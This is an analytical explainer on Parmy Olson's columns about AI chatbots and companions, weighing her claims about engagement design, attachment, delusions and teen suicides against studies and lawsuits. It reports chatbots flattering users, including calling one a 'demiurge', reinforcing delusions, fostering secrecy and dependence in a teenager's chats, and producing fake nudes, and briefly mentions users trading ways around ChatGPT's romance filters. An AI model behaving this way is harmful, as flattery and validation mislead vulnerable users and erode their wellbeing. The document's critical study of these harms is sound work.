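# Parmy Olson's columns on AI chatbots, companions and consumer harms

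## What has Parmy Olson written about chatbots and their users?

Parmy Olson is a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion. Since early 2025 she has written a series of columns about chatbots and the people who become attached to them. She argues that companies design chatbots to keep people talking, that this has harmed some users, especially teenagers, and that safeguards come only after the harm has happened.

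Olson reported for Forbes and the Wall Street Journal before she joined Bloomberg. She headed Forbes's London bureau from 2008 to 2012, then moved to San Francisco, and in 2012 published *We Are Anonymous*, a book on the hacker movement Anonymous. A later book, *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT and the Race That Will Change the World*, won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award in 2024. It follows the rivalry between OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the book, Olson worried about the hold of commercial interests over both laboratories, and in her chatbot columns she extends that worry to the people who use the products.

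The columns are signed opinion pieces. The Taipei Times, one of many newspapers that reprint them, adds a notice that the views are Olson's own and not necessarily those of Bloomberg's editorial board or owners. Olson mixes reporting with argument, often in the same sentence, so separating her findings from her conclusions takes some care.

### Terms and products

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Hadero (2024), writing for the Associated Press, distinguished companions from general-purpose chatbots, which answer questions and help with homework. Replika is a companion and ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, though some people use ChatGPT as a companion too. In *Admit it, you're in a relationship with AI*, Olson describes a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months, had given it a male name,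 and felt it was too late to "delete him".

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. Olson's most vivid example, in the column the Taipei Times carried, is a user's long exchange with ChatGPT about power and the self. ChatGPT first called the user smart, then an "Ubermensch", and finally a "demiurge", a being that created the universe. When the user admitted to intimidating people, ChatGPT recast this as a "high-intensity presence".

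Companies measure and try to raise engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product. In *With AI friends like these, who needs humans?*, Olson cites figures showing that people visit companion services about 180 times a month on average, far more often than they use tools for generating text or images.

Olson criticizes the makers of AI companions for removing two kinds of friction. The first is anything that slows or interrupts use, such as a compulsory break after half an hour, which technology companies mostly treat as a defect. Olson also uses the word for the difficulties of human relationships, in which friends hesitate, disagree and have troubles of their own. Tomasz Hollanek, a technology ethicist at the University of Cambridge whom she interviewed for *AI chatbots want you hooked*, wants developers to restore some friction through pauses, warnings and requests for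 consent.

Humanlike cues are design features that make software seem like a person. For example, when a friend of Olson's asked ChatGPT for tips on travelling with a baby, it gave advice and then casually asked where the family was going. Memory lets a chatbot recall earlier conversations and tailor its replies to the user. Olson's example in *ChatGPT's drive for engagement has a dark side* comes from the chats of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his death. ChatGPT suggested that he do something with "Room Chad Confidence", a reference to an internet meme. The example is rather weak because a chatbot could produce a teenage meme without recalling an earlier conversation. Memory differs from the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time, which Olson put at roughly 30 minutes of conversation for most chatbots in early 2025.

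Olson's columns cover products ranging from a toy to the world's most widely used chatbot. Curio Interactive sells a plush rocket called Grok, with a small computer inside that detects speech and answers in a high-pitched voice. The toy runs on OpenAI's technology and is unrelated to the Grok model from Elon Musk's company, which Olson also discusses. On Character.AI, people talk to avatars of celebrities and fictional characters. Google hired the company's founder, Noam Shazeer, in August 2024 and licensed its technology in a deal that the Wall Street Journal valued at $2.7 billion. Talkie, a similar app with a Chinese parent company, has more than six million monthly users in the United States, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Kindroid and Replika offer a friend or romantic partner, as does Xiaoice in China, which Olson says has more than 660 million users. ChatGPT outgrew them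 all during the period she was writing, going by her figures of 400 million active users in spring 2025 and 800 million a week by October.

### The columns

Olson's columns on the subject, in order of publication, with the thesis of each:

- Early 2025, *With AI friends like these, who needs humans?*: companions that agree to everything could leave people, and children especially, less able to cope with other humans.
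- Spring 2025, *AI chatbots want you hooked*: developers are building apps to create attachment, and the law, including the European Union's AI Act, barely touches the practice.
- 2 June 2025, *Ads Ruined Social Media. Now They're Coming to AI*: subscriptions have kept chatbots useful, and a turn to advertising will set their makers competing for attention, as social media companies did.
- July 2025, *ChatGPT's mental health costs are adding up*: flattery and humanlike design in mainstream chatbots feed dependence and, in some users, what the press calls AI psychosis, an informal label for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use.
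- 29 August 2025, *ChatGPT's Drive for Engagement Has a Dark Side*: whatever a court decides about the cause of Adam Raine's death, his chats show a product that fostered secrecy and dependence.
- 17 September 2025, *ChatGPT Teen Safeguards Can't Be Half-Hearted*: OpenAI's plans for parental controls and for age prediction, meaning software that estimates from behaviour whether a user is under 18, will help only if children cannot dodge them and parents can work them.
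- 16 October 2025, *OpenAI's Porn Pivot Is Problematic — But Lucrative*: OpenAI is turning to erotica because it has investors to repay and an enormous audience to earn money from.
- 11 November 2025, *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*: companies that give up open-ended chat, out of worry about liability and loss of control, may end up with safer and more focused products.
- 17 November 2025, *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*: the validation that ChatGPT gives its users makes it unfit for the young, although the case Olson opens with is that of a 30-year-old man.
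- Late December 2025, *Admit it, you're in a relationship with AI*: anyone who uses a chatbot has a relationship of sorts with it and should take charge of it, by changing the settings and by taking questions to real people.
- 7 January 2026, *Elon Musk AI's Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far*: Musk's Grok is the most disturbing of the mainstream AI tools, with an avatar that strips on command and a record of producing fake nude pictures of women.
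- 20 January 2026, *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*: financial pressure has driven OpenAI to advertising, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a last resort in 2024.
- 3 June 2026, *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out*: Google is moving advertisements into AI answers themselves, with chat agents that could keep users from ever clicking through to a website.

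The first column appears to date from the first months of 2025, since Olson refers to a 2024 lawsuit as filed "last year" and to the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek as new. The firm date for *AI chatbots want you hooked* is that of its reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, on 3 May 2025. Tribune Content Agency distributed *Admit it* with a 2025 copyright line, and The Star published it on 3 January 2026.

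Later events support only part of Olson's October column. Altman had just defended the plan for adult content by comparing it to R-rated films, and had promised that ChatGPT would act more like a friend for users who wanted that, Fortune (2025) reported. Five months later, Axios, in *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), described OpenAI as retreating from adult content and focusing on business tools and revenue. That fits Olson's view that OpenAI needs money, but counts against the word "lucrative" in her headline.

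These columns differ between outlets, which matters to anyone quoting them. Local editors change the headlines and run the pieces late. The September column reappeared six days later on the site of the Daily Herald in Everett, Washington, as *ChatGPT's youth safeguards must be robust, easy to set up*, and the Pennsylvania site TribLive published the August column eight days after Bloomberg did. Sometimes text is missing. In the Butler Eagle, Olson's sentence about ChatGPT reinforcing itself as Adam's closest confidant ends in a colon with no quotation after it, so readers of that paper got her charge without the words she based it on. Bloomberg's own page for the August column wrongly gives the family's name as "Raines", though Olson had it right by September.

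### How she works

Olson does a good deal of reporting for an opinion writer. Before the first column, she spent a year trying AI companions, and her two children played with Grok, a toy made by Curio, for months. Olson once watched her seven-year-old daughter colour a penguin while the toy responded enthusiastically to each remark. When it suggested keeping the picture and the girl disagreed, it immediately replied, "That's ok too!" Olson found this servility unnerving and noticed it in several other companions. She also reports that her children never got fully hooked, partly because the toy was slow to answer.

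Olson has interviewed heavy users of chatbots. "Elias", the pseudonym of a 14-year-old girl in Singapore, talked to Character.AI for two to five hours a day because she trusted it "way more with my thoughts" than she trusted people. A teenager in the United States reported five to seven hours. "Melissa", a retired counsellor who had been married three times, spent about three hours a day with a Kindroid bot named Lachlan and had ruled out another human partner. By the spring, Olson was writing that most of the teenage Character.AI users she had interviewed were on it for several hours a day. She does not say how many interviews she did or how she found the teenagers, and heavy users are probably the most likely to talk to a journalist about an app they love. The interviews are good evidence of what intense use is like for the user, but not of how common it is.

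She also talks to founders. Shazeer told her that a chatbot should know "all about your life" if the user wants it to. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, said her company was working on bots that would disagree more and suggest calling a friend. Other quotations in her columns are second-hand. Artem Rodichev, whose company Ex-Human builds companion platforms, predicted in an interview on Substack that by 2030 people would deal with "digital humans" more often than with organic ones. Olson took the "demiurge" exchange from a transcript shared by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a psychiatrist's remark about psychosis from the website Futurism.

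Companies' answers to Olson's questions are sometimes the firmest evidence in a column. When she asked OpenAI about a travel question its model had asked her friend, a spokesman replied that the model was following guidelines on "showing interest and asking follow-up questions" in casual conversation. This confirmed that the company had intended the behaviour, which outside observation could not have settled. Other answers were less informative. In August a spokeswoman told Olson that the memory feature "isn't designed to extend" conversations, and OpenAI left her questions about humanlike replies unanswered. In September Olson asked how ChatGPT would decide that a teenager was in enough distress to alert parents or the police, and whether human moderators would read the transcripts. OpenAI deferred its answers until the controls launched.

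From August 2025, Olson relies heavily on court filings. Her account of Adam Raine's chats comes from his parents' complaint, and her 17 November column begins with the claims of Jacob Irwin, whose suit was one of seven filed against OpenAI the week before. Plaintiffs choose what goes into a complaint, so the extracts may be accurate but not typical of the whole record. Olson concedes in August that nobody can know why Adam took his life. She also relies on a lawyer with a stake in the outcome. Meetali Jain, founder of the Tech Justice Law Project, was lead counsel in a suit against Character.AI and represented Adam's parents. She was also Olson's source for the July report of more than a dozen people with delusional episodes. Olson discloses Jain's role in both columns that quote her, but cites no independent check on that number.

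### From companion apps to ChatGPT

The first column mentions ChatGPT only briefly. Olson notes that it tries to block romantic prompts and that Reddit users trade ways around the filters, but she expresses alarm only about the companion apps. In the spring she wrote that mainstream chatbots contribute to the same problem, though they aren't designed as companions. On 2 June she still gave the paid products some credit, calling the subscription model "healthy for our wellbeing" and its products "designed to provide maximum utility". Yet in July she described large language models, which underlie all these chatbots, as "optimized to keep users emotionally engaged". It is hard to see how both descriptions could be true of the paid products, since people were paying for them in the same way in both months. After the Raine lawsuit ChatGPT became her main target, and it is the subject of her August,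 September and October columns and her November column on teenagers.

Olson's demands also hardened, though less steadily than the headlines suggest. In early 2025 she asked readers to be more sceptical, but she already proposed that apps impose breaks after 30 minutes or a daily limit of one hour. Her spring column left the choice to developers. By July she was calling for oversight, and in August she wanted companies to stop designing software "that pretends to understand or care". In September she accepted identity checks for users whose age was in doubt, despite privacy advocates' objections. In November she judged ChatGPT too dangerous for teenagers. By then, restrictions had already entered law and company policy. California had passed SB 243, a law on AI companions, and Character.AI had responded by announcing a ban on users under 18, according to *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids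 They Aim to Protect* (2025), an Information Technology and Innovation Foundation paper that opposes such bans.

At the turn of the year, Olson wrote the least prohibitive column of the series. In it, she describes the advice of Amelia Miller, a "Human-AI Relationship Coach", who tells clients to rewrite a chatbot's instructions so that it answers plainly, and to phone people they know. Olson endorses the advice and notes that users can customise ChatGPT in ways that TikTok never allowed. She leaves it to adults to apply the remedy themselves, and asks nothing of OpenAI or legislators.

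## How does Olson say chatbots make people attached, and is she right?

Olson argues that chatbots offer the comfort of company without its demands, that their makers profit when people stay longer, and that other people will come to seem like hard work by comparison. Research supports part of this. Flattery makes people more willing to return to a chatbot, and companies charge for features that deepen the bond. There is less evidence that humanlike cues create dependence. Her forecast about human relationships has the least support. Researchers have found small links between chatbot use and less time spent with other people, but nobody has yet shown that chatbots make other people seem harder to deal with.

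### The argument in five steps

Most of the argument is in the early 2025 essay, and later columns fill it out.

1. People need connection, and many lack it. Olson writes that almost a quarter of American adults and young people often feel socially isolated.
2. AI companions supply connection without the demands of a human relationship. Her evidence is interviews, in which several people told her they preferred the comfort and constant availability of their artificial friends.
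3. Flattery, memory, follow-up questions and humanlike cues deepen the bond. Here she relies on particular exchanges with chatbots, and on OpenAI's confirmation that it wanted its model to ask follow-up questions.
4. Companies gain from longer use. In the spring column that The Star reprinted, she quotes Artem Rodichev of Ex-Human, who thinks conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement" and boasts that users spend hours with his chatbots.
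5. Human relationships come to seem harder by comparison. This is a prediction. Olson writes about what "could" happen and argues by analogy: satellite navigation dulled people's sense of direction, and calculators arguably weakened mental arithmetic.

Her alarm depends mostly on the fifth step. If the first four steps were true but the fifth were false, an AI companion would be an absorbing pastime with clever pricing, which would be much less worrying.

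### Her examples

The toy rocket that agreed with everything Olson's daughter said is a good example of servility but poor evidence of attachment, because neither of Olson's children got fully hooked. Olson partly credits the slow replies for this and expects better technology to fix them. It may, but agreeableness alone was not enough to hook these two children.

Elias, the Singapore teenager who spent hours a day on Character.AI, told Olson "I don't have anyone I really trust", and said she had to add a "filter" when talking to friends or parents. Olson doesn't say whether the mistrust or the app came first. The same question applies to a survey Olson cites of 20 women who used Replika, by Iliana Depounti, a doctoral researcher at Loughborough University. Many of the women wanted compassion they no longer expected from partners or friends, and loneliness was their most common trait.

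Melissa, who talked to her Kindroid partner for three hours a day, comes closest to the fifth step, since she had ruled out another relationship with a human. But she had already been single for a decade, and she said she ruled it out because she did not want to nurse an ageing man. She said of meeting the bot, "Oh wow, I'm alive again". Olson finds its constant apologies somewhat ingratiating, but Melissa took them for kindness. It is hard to conclude from this evidence that she was harmed.

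OpenAI confirmed to Olson that ChatGPT's unprompted question about a family's travel plans was a result of its design. According to her spring column, the company's guidelines for the model also include empathy and "curiosity about the user". But OpenAI's spokesman was describing good manners, and did not concede that the company aims to keep people talking. The question surprised Olson's friend, who did not become attached to the chatbot.

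The woman who couldn't "delete him" is the most telling case. Amelia Miller met her in early 2025 while interviewing people for a project with the Oxford Internet Institute. According to the New Year column in The Star, Miller asked the woman and ChatGPT whether they ever fought, and learned that the woman sometimes lost patience with its limited memory and generic remarks. Olson lists memory among the features that keep people coming back, yet this woman stayed for 18 months despite ChatGPT's poor memory.

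Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest a different explanation. Human relationships end when people move away, drift apart or die, but a relationship with an AI companion can go on indefinitely, so the user has to end it on purpose. Some Replika users describe guilt and shame at abandoning a bot by deleting it. Knox and colleagues did not test their hypothesis about how this trait leads to harm, but it fits "It's too late" better than flattery does.

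Surveys suggest that such bonds are uncommon. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) describes a British survey of 750 people in which nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support and one in 50 said they had chosen time with an AI companion over a real person. Figures for young people are higher. Nonalgorithmic's *Who our children talk to at night* (2026) cites a finding by the JED Foundation, a youth mental health organisation, that 57% of middle and high school students turn to AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, though only 12% use it for friendship or companionship. Olson's interviewees therefore belong to a minority, but it could be a very large one, since more than a billion people use chatbots.

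### Who gains from longer use

In her early essay, Olson wrote that companion apps mostly charged "simple subscription fees". She feared that they would turn to advertising and then need to keep users hooked for as long as possible. But companies that charge for better memory already profit from attachment without advertising. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported in March 2025 that Character.AI, Replika and Nomi offered longer memories to paying users. Quartz's *AI sex sells. OpenAI wants a piece* described free trials that stop just as the conversation gets interesting, with further charges for longer chats and better recall. This strengthens Olson's case against companion apps, though it conflicts with the credit she gave to subscriptions in June 2025.

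Olson correctly forecast that chatbots would earn revenue from advertising, but the ads arrived in general-purpose products from OpenAI and Google, as her 2026 columns describe. Her further claim that advertising makes companies design for longer conversations needs separate evidence.

Meta already made its money from advertising. In spring 2025 it launched an app that presented its chatbot as an extension of the user's circle of friends, and Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) pointed out that the company's business depends on constantly increasing the time people spend with it. In a podcast quoted by FlowingData (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the reasoning by saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15. Asked whether AI would replace contact in person, he answered "probably not". Olson starts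 from the same unmet need but reaches the opposite conclusion. Knox and colleagues recount that Meta's internal rules also allowed "romantic or sensual" exchanges between its chatbots and children. Gautam Mukunda, not Olson, wrote the September 2025 Bloomberg column on that scandal.

Olson's best evidence that safeguards cost money is Replika. She writes that use of the app "plummeted" after the company removed erotic chat in early 2023, but she gives no figures. The fall suggests that people wanted the feature, but not necessarily that they were emotionally attached to the app. They may have left because it had got worse for them. Amanda Askell, who works on the philosophical side of alignment at Anthropic, complained that people often conflate "AI erotica and AI romantic relationships", 404 Media reported.

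Askell was responding to OpenAI's plan for adult content. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports that in August 2025 Sam Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not given ChatGPT a "sex bot avatar", and spoke of short-term measures that would "juice growth". Two months later Altman announced that verified adults would get erotica in December. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's pivot to porn is problematic*, argued that the motive was money, because businesses were struggling to make OpenAI's technology useful, which left its vast audience of ordinary users as a source of revenue.

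Others saw the same motive. Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank analysts had found that spending on ChatGPT had "stalled". *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes an expert on dating chatbots who said erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money". According to Axios, Altman made his announcement amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT.

OpenAI postponed the launch in December and again in March 2026, saying it needed to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, according to The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026). By the end of March, Axios was describing a retreat, citing a Financial Times report that testers had trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Gus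 Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school thought OpenAI had made a business decision because it did not want to frighten investors. Olson had thought OpenAI was moving towards erotica because it needed money. If Hurwitz is right, the same need later led it to back away, and getting people to use a chatbot for longer isn't always the best way for a company to earn.

### Do flattery and humanlike cues bring people back?

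The evidence on flattery is good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In cases where the community had said yes, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

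They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated its answers 9% higher.

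Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the flattery must have caused these differences. That is stronger support for Olson's third step than anything in her columns. However, participants said they intended to return after a single session, and Cheng and colleagues did not track whether they did.

Humanlike cues had less effect. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies were warm or machine-like, and found no significant effect on people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference either.

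The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied attachment in a March 2025 trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for longer, at 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. Yet for the same amount of use, they were less emotionally dependent than the text users (a regression coefficient of −0.11 on a five-point scale), though this advantage faded among heavy users.

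A more humanlike voice kept people talking longer, as Olson would expect, but did not make them more dependent than others who talked for the same amount of time. That comparison is slightly unfair to her, because if warmth creates dependence by lengthening conversations, holding the length constant hides some of the effect. Neither team varied the chatbot's memory, and the best reason to think memory matters is still that people pay for it.

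### Loneliness and heavy use

Participants in the same trial who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence. A companion study by the same institutions drew on more than four million conversations and a survey of 4,076 users. Platformer reported that, in both studies, the worrying signs were concentrated in the tenth of users who spent the most time with ChatGPT.

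These results do not show that heavy use makes people lonely. Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may simply talk longer. Something else may also cause both, since someone who moves to a new city, for example, will probably have fewer friends and more empty evenings. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but doesn't account for events during the study that made people lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the very slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks.

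Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the studies, told Platformer that they were "correlations from a preliminary study". In her spring column, Olson herself cites a 2022 study in which people who were lonely or had poor relationships tended to form the strongest attachments to AI, which suggests that loneliness often comes before the attachment.

Following people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more went on to feel more isolated. The second finding depends on a single survey question, however, and chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection.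 Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

The cleanest test is a trial in which some people get no companion. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups showed no significant difference in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships among the 155 people who finished. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive by nature, but participants only had to chat for ten minutes a day, far less than Melissa's three hours, and they received bonus payments for keeping it up.

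*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In another experiment from 2026, researchers assigned university students to a supportive chatbot, a randomly chosen fellow student or a journal. The fellow student reduced loneliness most, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on that experiment, thinks the length of the study matters, because a chat that feels good today may not help over several months. She compares chatbots to crisps, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else.

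The risk may also be greater for some users than for others. Stanford researchers found lower well-being among Character.AI users who had few social ties and used the chatbot for emotional support, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). These users have the most to gain from company, and they resemble the people Olson interviewed.

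### Do other people come to seem harder work?

Olson's last step is that chatbots take up time users would spend with other people and change what users expect of other people. The first claim has some support. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start were later more likely to treat it as a companion and confide in it, which fits Olson's view that the bond grows with use.

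Intensive users also spent less time with people in person. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with 0.17 of a standard deviation less time with people, and an increase of one standard deviation in that time was associated with about 0.14 of a standard deviation more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an estimated loss of well-being through reduced human contact of roughly 0.02 of a standard deviation, which is tiny. It is also uncertain whether the chatbot use or the reduced contact came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. The sample also included nobody under 18, and Olson worries most about teenagers.

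There is much less evidence about expectations. Zhang and colleagues suggest, much as Olson predicts, that a chatbot's constant availability could make the give and take of human relationships seem unrewarding, but they did not measure this. Miller described to Olson how it might happen. She said that asking someone for advice is a small act of vulnerability, and that people who take such questions to a chatbot lose practice at it. One of her clients spent his commute talking to ChatGPT and assumed that nobody he knew would want a call, though he admitted he would enjoy getting one himself. He may well have been shy before he started using ChatGPT.

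Olson's early essay also warned that AI could weaken people's skill at handling conflict. The sycophancy experiments partly support this, since people flattered by a chatbot were less willing to apologise. But this was a change of intention after one conversation, and a lost skill would take much longer to show.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, then had half of them prepare for it with an AI and the rest use the AI for something unrelated. Those who rehearsed were more likely to have the real conversation, the Association for Psychological Science reports. The chatbot's overly positive manner did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. If an agreeable chatbot made people seem difficult by comparison, those ratings should have been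 lower, though one rehearsal is much less exposure than several hours a day.

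## What harm does she attribute to chatbots, and how strong is the evidence?

Olson holds chatbots partly responsible for weaker critical thinking, delusions and teenage suicides. She has little evidence for the effect on critical thinking and largely admits this. Doctors' reports support the claim that a chatbot can reinforce the false beliefs of someone who is already ill or at risk, but she sometimes makes a broader claim. Her account of the suicides relies on disturbing chatbot conversations, but by December 2026 the courts had not decided whether those conversations caused any of the deaths.

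### Critical thinking

Olson opens her July 2025 column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, with the mildest of these harms, writing that professionals who use ChatGPT for their tasks "might lose critical thinking skills and motivation". She later mentions a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found a correlation between ChatGPT use and lower critical thinking skills, but she takes back much of her claim by writing that it is uncertain whether the result means AI will make people "stupider and more bored". She gives no figures from the study and does not explain how it measured critical thinking.

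To support Olson's opening line, researchers would have to show that people reason worse after months of using ChatGPT, even when they no longer have access to it. Someone who lets a chatbot draft a report will think less hard about that report, but this doesn't show that their ability to think has faded. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general included damage to critical thinking among the harms in lawsuits they brought against OpenAI in October 2026, but an allegation does not add to the evidence.

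### Delusions

Olson was at first careful in her claims about delusions. In July she called the mental health effects of generative AI "difficult to quantify" and described her evidence as anecdotal. The lawyer Meetali Jain had told her that in one month more than a dozen people had reported a "psychotic break or delusional episode" because of ChatGPT or, more recently, Google's Gemini. Olson also quoted Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, who said that chatbots could "fan the flames" of psychosis in vulnerable users, which implies that they worsen an existing problem.

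By late August, Olson had dropped this caution, writing in her column on Adam Raine, also in the Taipei Times, that ChatGPT's flattery "has resulted in psychosis among some of its users", without naming a source. In November, she again attributed the claim, this time to a lawsuit by Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin. Irwin had asked ChatGPT about his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it ranked the theory among the "most robust" systems ever proposed. According to the lawsuit, this praise helped push him into a psychotic episode.

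Jain's organisation represents Irwin and the plaintiffs in the other six suits of that week, so his suit is not independent support for what Jain told Olson in July. Some of the plaintiffs may also be among the people who contacted Jain in the summer. People who think a chatbot made them ill are especially likely to write to a lawyer known for suing chatbot companies, so their messages are a good reason to investigate but a poor guide to how common the problem is among hundreds of millions of users. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), but this larger collection has the same weakness.

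The transcript in which ChatGPT called a user a "demiurge" is better evidence in one respect, because readers can see what the chatbot wrote. Olson uses it to show how flattery can lead people towards ideas they had only toyed with. But she doesn't report what happened to the user, who may have believed the chatbot or just been amusing himself.

Clinicians are more cautious than Olson was in August. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the reported cases of AI psychosis can suggest how chatbots might do harm, but cannot establish that they cause or even worsen psychosis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier literature as mostly case reports, viewpoints and simulated experiments, with one published analysis, from Denmark, of how often the problem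 occurs.

The case reports show what worries doctors. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had set off the episode, but a chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media carried coded messages for him. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and gave him medication. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his parents said he now spent most evenings alone with an AI.

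In both cases the chatbot seems to have worsened an illness that it did not start. Many clinicians see the wider problem the same way. Clegg (2025), in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, found that early clinical commentary pointed to chatbots maintaining or amplifying false beliefs, especially when vulnerable people used them heavily. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) describes how people with psychosis have drawn new technology into their delusions for over a century, with some more recently believing that satellites or websites were controlling them. Unlike a satellite, a chatbot can agree with the delusion and add to it.

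In any one patient, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot amplified a delusion or created it. A first episode of psychosis is often the first sign that a person was vulnerable, so a doctor who looks for a prior weakness afterwards will usually find something. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that only vulnerable people are at risk. It models a user who revises beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require (an ideal Bayesian) and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead this user into a false belief. Forcing the chatbot to stick to facts reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose ten true facts bear on a theory, five for it and five against. A chatbot that mentions only the favourable five has said nothing false, but a user who takes them for a fair selection will become far too confident.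 The model shows that this could happen to a rational person, but it does not estimate how often it happens to real people.

Tests of chatbots have found the behaviour that the theory requires. Josh Au Yeung, a neurology registrar at King's College London, and his colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which a simulated user becomes increasingly deluded. Clegg reports that every model they tested failed to some degree to challenge the delusions, refuse harmful requests or steer the user towards help. Claude 4 did best and Gemini 2.5 Flash worst. Those models are now old, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found similar behaviour in the chatbots of August 2026. It used transcripts from 18 people who said they had been through a delusional spiral to build 677 conversation histories, with 12,591 turns in all, and tested the chatbots for 16 behaviours associated with such spirals.

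These tests measure what chatbots write in difficult conversations, not whether those conversations make people ill. In the closest controlled evidence on people, Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot made participants more certain they were right in a quarrel, a much milder effect than psychosis. Olson's July claim, that chatbots can make things worse for vulnerable users, is therefore plausible and has some clinical support. Her August claim goes beyond the evidence. The difference may matter less for the companies than it seems, since a chatbot that agrees with someone who is ill can do them serious harm whether or not it caused the illness.

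### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that he became emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. Olson described the case in July and kept to what the suit alleged, including that the chatbot manipulated him through "deceptive, addictive and sexually explicit interactions". She also reported that Google denied playing a key role in making the technology.

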